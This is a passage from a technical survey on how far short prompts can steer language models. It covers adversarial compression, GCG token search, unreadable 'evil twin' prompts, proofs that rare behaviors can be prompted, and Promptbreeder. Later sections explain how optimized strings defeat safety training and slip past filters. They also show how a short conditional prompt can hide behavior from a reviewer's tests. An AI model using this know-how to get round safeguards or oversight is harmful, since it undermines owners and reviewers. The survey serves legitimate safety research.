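The theorem doesn't contradict the universality proofs, in which one fixed transformer runs every program, because those proofs work under different conditions. Yu and colleagues reply that the proofs use soft prompts or specially constructed transformers, which is true but doesn't fully explain the difference, because their own theorem also covers constructed transformers that meet its assumptions. The relevant assumptions are that attention has a fixed maximum sharpness and that the model must begin its answer straight after the query. The transformer of Qiu and colleagues meets neither, because it calculates with more digits as the run gets longer, which lets it keep picking out individual tokens, and it writes intermediate steps before the answer. In the Llama demonstration, each call contains only a system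 prompt and two symbols, so the text never gets long enough for dilution to matter. Neither proof conflicts with the counting argument, because neither limits the length of the program.

The bounds in these theorems contain constants that grow exponentially with the size of the numbers inside the model, so the relevant prompt lengths may lie far beyond any existing context window. Yu and colleagues ran a small test of real models on 90 problems from the AIME competitions of 2023 to 2025. The short prompt was a general instruction. The medium prompt was a hint for the specific problem, made by condensing its solution to about a tenth of its length. The long prompt contained the hints for all 90 problems. The table shows how many problems each model solved at the first attempt.

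| Prompt | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 70B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| "Please provide a strict proof step by step" | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| The hint for that problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| All 90 hints | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

We can learn little about the effect of prompt length from the large effect of the single hint, because the hint gives away the method. Comparing the single hint with the full set is fairer, since both prompts contain the relevant hint. With the other 89 hints added, each model solved between 7 and 16 fewer problems. In one case, a model applied a counting technique from another problem's hint to a question about logarithms. But every model still did far better with all 90 hints than with none, so the long prompt distracted the models without making them lose track of the query. The short instruction left the number of solved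 problems exactly unchanged for all four models, and did so again when each model had ten attempts, which is odd because the answers were sampled.

Results from prompt optimizers suggest that keeping a prompt's length proportional to the answer's, as Yu and colleagues advise, is not a reliable rule. GEPA's page-long prompt for the query writer, which outputs only a single search query, was part of a large gain in accuracy.

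### Searching for the shortest prompt

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, started from the other end. They took a particular text and looked for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce it. Their purpose was to test whether a model has memorized a text, which matters in copyright disputes. They define the adversarial compression ratio of a text $y$ for a model $M$ as

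$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the text and $x^*$ is the shortest prompt from which $M$ outputs exactly $y$ under greedy decoding. If the ratio is above 1, they count the text as memorized, on the grounds that whatever the prompt leaves out must come from the weights.

Nobody can try every prompt, so a program called MiniPrompt estimates the ratio of the target text's length to that of the shortest prompt that produces it. It starts with five random tokens and swaps single tokens to make the target more probable, using GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a method from research on bypassing models' safety training. If the model outputs the target exactly, MiniPrompt tries again with one token fewer. If 200 rounds of swaps fail, it adds five tokens and allows more rounds. The true shortest prompt may be shorter than the one it finds, so the measured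 ratio is a lower bound.

With Pythia-1.4B, a small open model whose training data are public, famous quotations had an average ratio of 1.17, and 47% had a ratio above 1. When Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the quotations, the average fell to 0.68 and the share above 1 fell to 11%, so the test mostly detects exact wording. They also tried sentences from Associated Press articles of November 2023, which are newer than the model, and 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens. They found no prompt shorter than the text for any of these.

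The random strings were almost certain to fail. With about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, at most about one string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself, so the chance of finding even one among 100 was no more than about 0.2%. In practice, prompts control even less of such strings than this limit allows. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), which searched for prompt tokens one at a time, found that when the target output was chosen at random, one prompt token controlled much less than one token of output.

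The news sentences are more informative because a model can predict much of ordinary English, so the counting argument doesn't rule out prompts shorter than the sentence. MiniPrompt may have failed to find them.

A later test supports this suspicion. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to Llama 2 13B, using a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. He said that "you're allowed to think about the worst possible scenario" but must then act on it. They found a 22-token prompt for the 23 tokens of the full remark, a ratio of 1.05. The prompt is mostly gibberish, but it contains "allowed", "worst", "think" and "possible scenario". The model seems to reconstruct the sentence from the prompt as if from scrambled notes.

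Cooper and colleagues, however, used a looser standard of success than an exact match under greedy decoding. They required only that the geometric mean of the target tokens' probabilities be at least 0.9, which allows a 23-token sentence to have a total probability as low as 9%. They loosened the standard because the original check proved unreliable. In 11 of 16 runs, the released code reported success for a prompt that failed to reproduce the target under greedy decoding, since tiny numerical differences could change one token and therefore the tokens after it. They don't claim that the published figures contain this error. Still, the ratios from 2024 are best treated as approximate, and a ratio slightly above 1 is weak evidence of memorization.

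Cooper and colleagues also gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, prompts containing 50-token passages from Wikipedia and asked it to repeat them word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of the passages from its training data and 70.6% of newer ones. A prompt somewhat longer than the desired output is therefore often enough to produce it, whether or not the model has seen the text before. By the counting argument, almost no patternless text can be produced by a much shorter prompt.

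*Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) compares the ratio to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes a computer output a given string. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, but a few lines of code can print a million digits of pi. Similarly, how much protection a limit on prompt length can offer against a given output depends largely on whether a prompt much shorter than that output can produce it.

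### How much protection the limits give

Neither Yu and colleagues nor Schwarzschild and colleagues make the following informal argument. Nearly all of the $10^{470}$ hundred-token outputs are meaningless strings, and no owner needs protection from those. The outputs an owner wants or fears mostly follow a pattern that someone can usually describe in a sentence, such as "flatter the user", "never admit uncertainty" or "recommend our own product". If the model follows instructions, that sentence is itself a short prompt for the behavior. The $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts reach only a vanishingly small fraction of outputs, but they include every ten-token instruction that anyone has ever written.

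Schwarzschild and colleagues note in a footnote that the prompt "count from 1 to 1000" can make a chat model write out a thousand numbers, an extreme case in which the ratio of output length to prompt length is very high without any memorized text. They set such prompts aside because their concern is copyright, but these prompts matter most to someone who wants to limit what an optimizer can do. A short prompt can also make behavior conditional. For example, "Behave normally unless the user mentions a refund" specifies a behavior that a reviewer's tests might never trigger.

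A short description of a task is not always enough to make a model do it. A model told to factor a 600-digit number will probably fail, because the instruction doesn't give it the ability. Safety training or another instruction may also make the model refuse, but a refusal of one wording doesn't show that no short prompt works. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat a system prompt telling it to abstain from famous quotations. The model refused at first, but produced the quotation when they added a few optimized tokens. For five quotations, the average ratio of quotation length to optimized prompt length was above 4 both with and without that system prompt.

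Length limits protect against behaviors that require a lot of unpredictable information that the weights lack. The missing population figure in the Madeira example has six digits, or about 20 bits, so a prompt can supply it in a few tokens. A table of 10,000 unrelated six-digit figures needs almost 13,000 tokens even with perfect packing. A 1,000-token prompt therefore cannot hold such a table, a large collection of passwords, or arbitrary answers to many thousands of questions.

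A limit on prompt length restricts only the information in the prompt itself. It bounds the number of outputs that prompts can produce for any one input, but the input can carry information of its own. "Copy out the second article" is a short prompt, but its output can be as long and as unpredictable as the article. If the system has a tool that fetches web pages, a prompt of a dozen tokens can instruct the model to open a page and follow the instructions there, which can be as long as the context window allows.

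## How far short machine-optimized prompts have been shown to reach

The counting argument rules out almost nothing when the desired output is a single token. A vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about $10^{48}$ ten-token prompts, more than enough for every possible next token to have its own. Whether some prompt actually produces a given token depends on the trained model, and researchers have mostly investigated this with programs that build prompts token by token.

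### Choosing token swaps with gradients

Suppose a researcher wants ten tokens that, placed before "On Tuesday the committee will discuss the", make the model continue with "umbrella". She could start with ten random tokens and improve them one at a time. Each position could hold any of 65,535 other tokens, so there are about 655,000 possible single swaps, and running the model on all of them would be slow.

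Gradients offer a shortcut, because the model's output changes smoothly as the vector for a token changes. Anyone who has the weights can therefore calculate, for each position, the direction in which a small movement of the vector would raise the probability of "umbrella" fastest. Let $L$ be the negative logarithm of that probability, $e_i$ the vector at position $i$, and $e_v$ the vector of a candidate token $v$. Putting $v$ at position $i$ changes $L$ by roughly

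$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_i)\cdot \nabla_{e_i} L.$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient $\nabla_{e_i} L$ for all ten positions, and the program can use it to estimate the effect of all 655,000 swaps at once.

The estimates are rough because the formula is accurate for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The program therefore runs the model on a sample of the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats from the new prompt. It stops when "umbrella" is the most probable next token or when it reaches its time limit. $L$ does not reward grammar or sense, so the result may contain "rain" among word fragments, punctuation and bits of code.

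This kind of search goes back to HotFlip (2018), which changed single characters to fool text classifiers. AutoPrompt (2020) searched for token strings that improved a model's answers on tasks such as sentiment analysis. GCG, which MiniPrompt also uses, followed in 2023.

Gradient search needs the model's weights and the exact wording of the target. A prompt optimizer such as GEPA usually has neither. Gradient search is therefore better evidence about which prompts exist than about which ones an ordinary optimizer would find.

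### Reaching a single token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrowed their definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how far an input can steer a system. In their version, the system is a language model with a fixed text $x_0$, and the input is a prompt $u$ in front of that text. The reachable set contains every output that some prompt of at most $k$ tokens can produce:

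$$R_y^k(x_0) = \{\,y : \text{some } u \text{ with } |u|\le k \text{ makes the model continue } u + x_0 \text{ with } y\,\}.$$

They assume greedy decoding, and because nobody can list the whole set for a real model, they define a measure that a sample can estimate. A model is *k-ε controllable* on a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of texts and target outputs if

$$\Pr_{(x_0,\,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,y \notin R_y^k(x_0)\,\big] \le \epsilon,$$

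which means that at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the targets are out of reach for prompts of up to $k$ tokens.

The experiments used Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens and three open models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. The target was always a single token. The program first built prompts of up to three tokens, one token at a time, by trying every token in the vocabulary in front of the existing text and keeping the best. If that failed, it used GCG to search for prompts of 4, 6, 8 and finally 10 tokens.

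| Target token | Size of the test | Reached with at most ten prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The token that really comes next in the article | 5,000 pairs (500 for Falcon-40b) | Falcon-7b 97.2%, Llama-7b 98.6%, Falcon-40b 97.0% |
| One of the model's own 75 likeliest next tokens | 1,875 pairs (750 for Falcon-40b) | At least 85% for every model, 86.9% on average |
| A token drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary | 616 pairs, Falcon-7b only | 46.4% |

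The top row is the least surprising, because the true next token is often among the model's top predictions even without an added prompt. The 75 most likely tokens are a harder test, since the 75th usually has a very low probability. The last row is the closest to a test of whether a prompt can make the model output anything at all, and the search failed there more than half the time.

Among the random targets that the search reached, the required prompt length barely depended on how likely the token had been. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely after the program added four tokens or fewer. An output's low probability under the normal prompt is therefore weak evidence that no short prompt produces it. For the true next tokens, the share of failures fell roughly exponentially as the prompt got longer, but nobody knows whether that trend continues beyond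 ten tokens.

The 46.4% is a lower bound, because a failed search may have missed a prompt that works, and each GCG run lasted only about two minutes on the smaller models. In a later experiment by other researchers, described below, the same algorithm did better in 90% of cases when it started from a sensible English guess instead of arbitrary tokens. Some of the 330 random targets that Bhargava and colleagues failed to reach may well have had a prompt of ten tokens or fewer.

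The program looked for a new prompt for every pair, so each success concerns one passage and one output token, and the high percentages don't measure the share of *behaviors* that ten tokens can produce. A prompt optimizer has to find one prompt that works for every question users might ask, and the answers run to hundreds of tokens. A single token can still matter if it is the "Yes" or "No" that decides which branch a pipeline takes. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs, chatbots and models with tools to future work.

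### A bound for one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a condition under which no prompt of a given length can work. The condition concerns the weighted average that a single self-attention layer computes at each position, which combines contributions from the fixed text and the prompt.

Suppose that at position $i$ the layer should output a certain vector. The fixed text's contribution may partly point in the wrong direction, meaning at right angles to the desired vector. To get the desired output, the prompt has to cancel that part exactly. But each prompt token can receive only a limited weight and contribute a vector of limited length, so $k$ tokens can cancel only so much. The desired output is unreachable if, at any position $i$,

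$$\big\|Y^{\max,i}_{x,\perp}\big\| > k\,\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u .$$

The left side is the length of the wrong-way part when the layer receives the fixed text alone. On the right, $\sigma_v M_u$ is the maximum length of the vector one prompt token can contribute, $e^\alpha$ is the largest unnormalized weight that token can receive, and $g_i$ is the total unnormalized weight of the fixed text. The threshold is proportional to $k$, so doubling the prompt's length doubles how much it can cancel.

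Here $\alpha$ depends on the largest factors by which the layer's weight matrices can stretch a vector. Because $\alpha$ appears in an exponent, the threshold can be far too loose, so many outputs that pass the test may still be unreachable.

The theorem does not directly establish which words a full model can produce, because a real transformer stacks many such layers with other components between them. Bhargava and colleagues describe the extension to several layers as an open problem. The later theorems of Yu and colleagues cover whole transformers but may hardly constrain prompts of practical length. Neither result explains why the search failed for half of Falcon-7b's random targets.

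### When ordinary requests fail

Ten optimized tokens could often make a 2023 model output an arbitrary word, but two 2026 studies found that newer models don't always do simple things when asked in plain English.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested three small chat models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. In one task, the user asked for a positive number and specified whether it should be even or odd. Each conversation began with an unrelated opening written by another model, the request included five worked examples, and the exchange could last up to five turns. Only Qwen3-4B passed the formal test, although SmolLM3-3B answered most requests correctly and the paper describes Gemma3-4B's results as strong on average.

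Cheng and colleagues call an output controllable if the model can reach it from at least 90% of conversation openings. To estimate this, they sample many openings, send a batch of requests after each, and keep only the outputs that occurred after every sampled opening. A model that is accurate on average can therefore still fail the test. If it never gives an odd number after one of the sampled openings, the estimate excludes odd numbers.

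They also derive how many requests they need. Suppose there are $N$ possible outcomes, and we want to be sure with confidence $1-\delta$ that we have seen every outcome that turns up in at least a share $p$ of requests. The number of requests $m$ must satisfy

$$m \ge \max\!\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right).$$

With two outcomes, 95% confidence and $p = 5\%$, the bound gives 72 requests per opening. It requires no knowledge of how the model works, so it is useful for testing rented models. The guarantee holds only for the chosen requests, openings and measure.

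Other tasks gave mixed results. With five examples and five turns, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could produce text at every requested level of formality, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Without examples, none of the three could, and the models often overshot after being told both the requested formality and the formality they had produced. When asked for a sentence with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Qwen3-4B tended to produce stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones did better, so these failures may not carry over to the much larger models that companies now sell.

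These failures are consistent with the results of Bhargava and colleagues, who counted a target as reached if one prompt in $10^{48}$ produced it after one particular passage. *GenCtrl* deliberately ignores any outcome that occurs in less than a share $p$ of ordinary requests, so it would miss a rare wording that works perfectly. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input produces each extreme of the formality scale. A working prompt surely exists for most of these tasks, and the study measures how often people who ask normally will find one.

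Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, report better results for plain instructions. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on targets at three levels of detail. In one example, the broadest target is to express autonomy, the next to do so through self-directed choice, and the most specific to use the word "self-authored". Another model graded how well each response met the target, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent English, for a combined score from 0 to 4. With a plain instruction, Gemma-2-9B averaged 2.96, 3.21 and 3.12 at the three levels. On the most specific sentiment targets, such as working in the word "hooray", it scored 0.00 without a plain instruction and 2.99 with one.

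According to the paper's abstract, control often degrades for finer targets, but the sharp decline occurred with methods that alter the model's internal activations, two of which fell almost to zero at the most specific level. Prompting remained effective, with a few exceptions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.10 on the most specific language targets with a bare instruction and 3.15 when given three examples.

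Models don't reliably follow ordinary requests, but that does little to protect an owner who wants to restrict a prompt optimizer. The optimizer keeps only the wordings that work, so it can get past the kind of failure that *GenCtrl* measures. The owner's safety instructions are also ordinary requests, so a model told to "never give a figure you cannot source" is not guaranteed to obey after every opening.

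### Unreadable prompts that work like readable ones

Token-level searches usually produce prompts that look like nonsense. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) asked whether such a string can have the same effect as a normal prompt, even on long answers. They call a string that does so an "evil twin".

To compare two prompts, they compare the probability distributions over answers that the prompts give rise to. If $p^*$ is the original prompt and $p$ its proposed twin, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

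$$d_{KL}(p^*\|p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\big[\ln P(d\mid p^*) - \ln P(d\mid p)\big].$$

To estimate the distance between a prompt and its twin, one lets the model answer the original prompt, then checks how much less probable the same answers are under the twin. The distance is zero only if the two prompts produce identical distributions of answers. To find a twin, the program collects 100 answers to the original prompt and uses GCG to search for the string that makes those answers most probable.

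For comparison, Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the same 100 answers and asked it to guess the prompt. For the original "Describe the star formation process," GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a distance of 16.3. The optimized string, roughly "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" with a few Cyrillic letters in the middle, had a distance of 4.4. They repeated the comparison with 100 instructions and Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. GCG's string was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in 92% of cases when GCG started from that guess, but in only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

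A KL divergence of 4.4 means that a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable under the twin, and 16.3 means it is about 12 million times less probable. Yet someone who asked GPT-4's question about new stars would still get a good explanation of star formation. Small differences in phrasing multiply into enormous ratios over a long answer, so KL divergence counts many differences that no user would care about. GCG was also minimizing KL divergence, while GPT-4 was only asked for a plausible prompt. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that nonsense can closely match a prompt's effect, but it is weaker evidence that nonsense works better than a paraphrase.

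Melamed and colleagues also tested their 100 strings, which they had optimized only on Vicuna-7B, on a range of open and commercial models. They used a more practical standard, with GPT-4 judging whether each response answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro earned the top rating for 75 strings, Vicuna-7B for 71, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. The strings therefore rely on something that these models share, and a person who can't see a commercial model's weights can optimize a string on an open model and try it on the commercial one. In a separate test with models of different sizes from one family, strings transferred better from larger models to smaller ones than the reverse.

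Adding a penalty for unnatural text made the strings more readable but less faithful to the original prompt.

### What the strings are made of

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied how such strings work. They had the open model Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia, then used a version of GCG to find ten-token prompts that made it write exactly the same continuations. The continuations averaged 8.4 tokens, and the original passages averaged 39. Ten tokens can therefore produce a short sentence, a longer target than the single tokens Bhargava and colleagues tested. But the analysis covered only the 208 cases in which the search succeeded, and the model had already written every target in response to normal text.

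They removed tokens, replaced them and changed their order, and found that tokens play four different roles:

- The last token has by far the most influence and is almost never removable. It usually connects to the beginning of the output as naturally as two neighboring words in ordinary text.
- Some tokens do nothing. The researchers could shorten 73% of the prompts without changing the output, probably because the search must fill all ten places whether or not it needs them.
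- Keywords have a loose connection in meaning to the output, and only related words can replace them, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".
- Fillers have to be there, but many unrelated tokens would do just as well.

Some replacements had effects that a reader could have predicted. One string produced a sentence that ended "making it the largest city in Arizona". Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in the string changed the ending to "the largest city in Canada". The model was evidently combining the meanings of separate tokens, though without normal grammar. Order still mattered, because shuffling the tokens destroyed the output almost completely, even when the last token stayed in place.

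Normal prompts were similar in many of these respects. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original passages without changing what the model wrote next, and the last token again mattered most. This suggests that unreadable prompts work through the model's usual way of processing text, which depends less on grammar than human reading does.

Explaining a string after seeing its output is easier than predicting the output from the string. The four authors could see the output when they marked which tokens looked important, and their judgments matched the experiments fairly well. Tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 possible substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. But a reviewer approving a prompt before use would see only the string.

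Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, extended the analysis to 17 open models and a small model that they trained on children's stories, using whole words as tokens. The most influential tokens were mostly punctuation marks and nouns. For the two models whose training data they could check, the words in optimized prompts were rarer in that data than the words in normal prompts. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models may learn less stable responses to rare tokens, which would give the search more to exploit.

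Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations could tell optimized prompts from normal ones with high accuracy, even when they used only a few of the activations. In most cases, however, switching off those activations disrupted optimized prompts no more than normal ones, so the features that distinguish an optimized prompt may not be the ones that make it work.

A reviewer would be unlikely to miss a string of this kind in a system prompt, and a simple automatic check for improbable text could catch it too. Working out what the string does is harder. An owner can avoid that problem by rejecting every unreadable prompt, but then loses whatever performance those prompts would have added. This policy also does not protect against a readable prompt with an unexpected effect, such as the trivia-filled prompt GEPA produced when its metric was reversed.

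### Strings that overcome safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and researchers have used token-level search to find strings that make the models answer anyway. Melamed and colleagues note that one such search method, GCG, was first used this way on open models such as Llama, and that the strings it found also worked on commercial models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2025, Melamed, McCabe and Huang described overcoming safety training as the typical purpose of this kind of search and cited a series of successes from 2023 and 2024. Those successes were on models of that time and don't measure how well the latest models resist.

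Known defenses against optimized strings include filters that reject improbable text and a step that paraphrases the user's message before the model sees it. Both rely on the strings being unnatural and fragile, so they would do less against a readable prompt that persuades the model. A company that filters its users' messages also may not think to filter the system prompt that its own optimizer has written. The optimizer has a further advantage over an ordinary attacker because it writes the system prompt, which takes priority over users' messages.

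Optimizing a prompt only for accuracy does not particularly favor such strings unless the metric penalizes refusals, as it can penalize admissions of ignorance.

### A proof that rare behaviors can be prompted

Successful attacks on existing models don't show whether better training could make a model immune. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, training that makes a bad behavior rarer without removing it altogether cannot make a model immune to prompts that elicit it.

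They give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behavior, such as politeness, and describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved ($P_-$) and one well behaved ($P_+$):

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+ .$$

The weight $\alpha$ may be tiny. The prompt then acts as evidence about which source is writing. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt $s$ the odds that the bad source will write the next sentence are

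$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

A prompt made of sentences that are typical of the bad source raises these odds. Wolf and colleagues assume that each new sentence from that source adds more than a fixed amount $\beta$ to the logarithm of the odds on average, however long the text already is. They also assume that the bad source's average score stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt. It follows that, for any $\epsilon > 0$, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and that a prompt of

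$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences is long enough.

This result is strong because the number of sentences needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ lies between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. If $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 30, the bad source starts with a weight of about one in ten trillion, but four sentences are still enough when $\beta = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. Further training that made the bad source a million times rarer would add only about one and a half sentences.

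Two common safeguards help only a little more. Generating $n$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds $\ln(n)/\beta$ sentences to the required prompt, which is less than one sentence for a thousand answers if $\beta = 10$. Putting a fixed protective instruction at the beginning adds an amount roughly proportional to the instruction's length, by an estimated factor of 1.5 to 3. Therefore, if an owner locks a paragraph of safety rules and lets an optimizer edit the rest of the prompt, the theorem guarantees a way around the rules once the optimizer is allowed to write a few times as much text as the owner did.

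One of the theorem's assumptions, that the behavior has a nonzero probability, is easy for real models to meet because a standard language model gives every sentence at least some probability. The formula still doesn't guarantee a short prompt for every behavior. For a long text without any pattern, $1/\alpha$ is about as large as the number of such texts, so the guaranteed prompt is no shorter than the text itself, which is consistent with the counting argument.

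The assumption about $\beta$ is more open to dispute. Developers train chat models to stay polite when a user is rude, so a rude message from the *user* is weak evidence of how the assistant will reply. If further rude sentences soon stop adding evidence, the odds may never shift to favor a rude reply. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker form of the argument holds if the evidence per sentence declines slowly as the prompt grows, but it would fail if the decline were rapid. They present the two-source mixture as one way of modeling a language model and leave testing how well real models fit it to future work.

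Experiments by Wolf and colleagues give the assumption some support. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so they used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had trained to be disagreeable as a stand-in for the bad source. Text in that copy's manner changed the original model's behavior after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted, and a protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimated $\beta$ was also about five times larger for the model after safety training than before it. They conjecture that such training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. *Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the limits of safety training from different assumptions.

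The prompts in the proof consist of sentences that openly display the unwanted behavior, so a reviewer would probably notice them. The theorem does not rule out shorter or less conspicuous prompts, because its formula gives only a sufficient length. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could in theory be a guardrail. By their estimates, the limit would have to be a few sentences, much shorter than GEPA's page-long prompt for the query writer.

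## How language models search for better prompts

Most prompt optimizers have a language model write new prompts rather than searching token by token. These prompts are mostly ordinary sentences about the task, because a model trained on human text rarely writes anything else.

An early method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), showed a model some questions with their answers and asked it to guess the instruction behind them. Its developers also tried repeated rounds of rewriting. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) reports that quality levelled off after about three rounds and they dropped the idea. Two other methods from 2023 kept the repeated rounds. OPRO shows the model its earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. EvoPrompt starts from a set of handwritten prompts and has the model alter and combine them. In both, people wrote the instructions for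 rewriting prompts, and those instructions stay the same throughout the search, whereas Promptbreeder rewrites them too.

### One generation of Promptbreeder

Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 units, each with two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The answering model receives the first task-prompt with the question and writes some working, then receives the second task-prompt and gives its final answer. The mutation-prompt is an instruction for rewriting task-prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." A unit's fitness is the number of correct answers it produces on 100 questions drawn at random from the training set.

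For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the user supplies one sentence: "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral." Promptbreeder combines it with a random mutation-prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step", and the model uses the result to write a starting task-prompt. One such prompt was an instruction to break the problem into smaller parts. Another read "Do NOT use words to write your answer."

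Suppose a tournament compares these two units, and they get 74 and 61 questions right (invented scores). Promptbreeder replaces the loser with a copy of the winner, then changes the copy. In the simplest case, the model receives the copy's mutation-prompt, perhaps a request to explain the instruction as if to a child, followed by the task-prompt. The model might write "Cut the story into little steps and do one sum at a time", which becomes the copy's new task-prompt. The winner stays unchanged, so a bad rewrite takes up only one place in the population. A generation ends once each of the 50 units has been compared with another.

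The mutation-prompt can change as well. The model then receives "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:" with the mutation-prompt after it, and Promptbreeder immediately uses the result to rewrite the task-prompt. If $P$ is a task-prompt, $M$ a mutation-prompt, $H$ the instruction for improving mutation-prompts, and + joins two texts, the two steps are

$$P' = \text{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \text{LLM}(H + M).$$

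Mutation-prompts have no score of their own. One spreads through the population only if the task-prompts it produces keep winning.

Promptbreeder has nine mutation operators in five classes and picks among them at random.

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Direct mutation | The model rewrites a task-prompt, or writes a new one from the task description alone |
| Estimation of distribution | The model continues a list of prompts from the current population, or a list of past winners |
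| Hypermutation | The model writes or improves a mutation-prompt, which then rewrites the task-prompt |
| Lamarckian mutation | The model reads a correct worked solution and guesses the instruction that led to it |
| Crossover and context shuffling | Promptbreeder swaps in another unit's task-prompt, or exchanges worked examples |

One operator lists prompts from worst to best but deliberately tells the model that they run from best to worst. The model tended to write something very similar to the last entry, and the false label made its proposals more varied. In another operator, Fernando and colleagues left out the scores because, in early trials, the model did not use them and copied entries from the list.

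### What Promptbreeder found

Fernando and colleagues tested the evolved prompts on PaLM 2-L, a large Google model of the time. The table shows accuracy on grade-school math (GSM8K), multiple-choice algebra (AQuA-RAT), common sense (CSQA) and simple addition and subtraction (AddSub). None of the prompts included worked examples. Plan-and-Solve+ is a human-written prompt with an instruction to make a plan before solving the problem.

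| Source of the prompt | GSM8K | AQuA-RAT | CSQA | AddSub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve+ | 60.5% | 39.4% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| APE | 77.9% | 45.7% | 67.3% | 72.2% |
| OPRO | 80.2% | not given | not given | not given |
| Promptbreeder | 83.9% | 62.2% | 85.4% | 87.8% |

OPRO's prompt for GSM8K was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Promptbreeder's was the word "SOLUTION" with a stray quotation mark, and its second task-prompt was empty. "SOLUTION" plausibly works because it often appears above a worked answer in the model's training data, which makes a worked answer the most likely continuation. We can't attribute the 3.7-point gap to a particular feature of the search, because the two methods differ in several ways. For example, OPRO scores its prompts on a small fixed set of problems.

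Some of the winning prompts would mislead a reader about the task. The one for common sense begins "Solve the multiple choice math word problem", although the questions are about topics such as where to find a revolving door that doubles as a security measure. The error came from the researchers' task description and survived the whole search, presumably because it did little harm to the score. For AddSub, the second task-prompt was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." A reviewer could infer much less about the metric from these prompts than from the optimized haiku prompt.

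When Promptbreeder's units also contained worked examples, the task-prompts often became nonsense. One prompt for translating English into German turned into a line of machine code. The examples already showed the model what to do, so the wording of the prompt hardly affected the score, and selection had little basis for favoring readable prompts. Promptbreeder also samples its proposals at high temperature and sometimes puts random characters in front of a prompt to help a stalled search find new ones. A language model used as proposer is therefore likely, but not certain, to produce readable prompts.

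The evidence on which operators matter is mixed. On GSM8K, writing a new mutation-prompt from scratch and applying it produced a fitter child 42% of the time, compared with 12% for direct mutation and 6.3% for Lamarckian mutation. Some of these successes must be luck, because parent and child are scored on different questions, and a prompt with a true accuracy of 80% will typically score between 72% and 88% on 100 random questions.

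Fernando and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, in smaller runs with 10 units and 200 evaluations. Removing a part usually lowered fitness. The most valuable part was the varied rewording of the task description at the start. The evolution of mutation-prompts, which gives the method its "self-referential" label, mattered less. The Lamarckian operator seldom helped on GSM8K. It mattered most when the task description was useless, because the search then had to recover the task from answers that the metric marked correct. On a hate-speech classification task described only as "Solve the Problem", the full method reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 64.6% without that operator.

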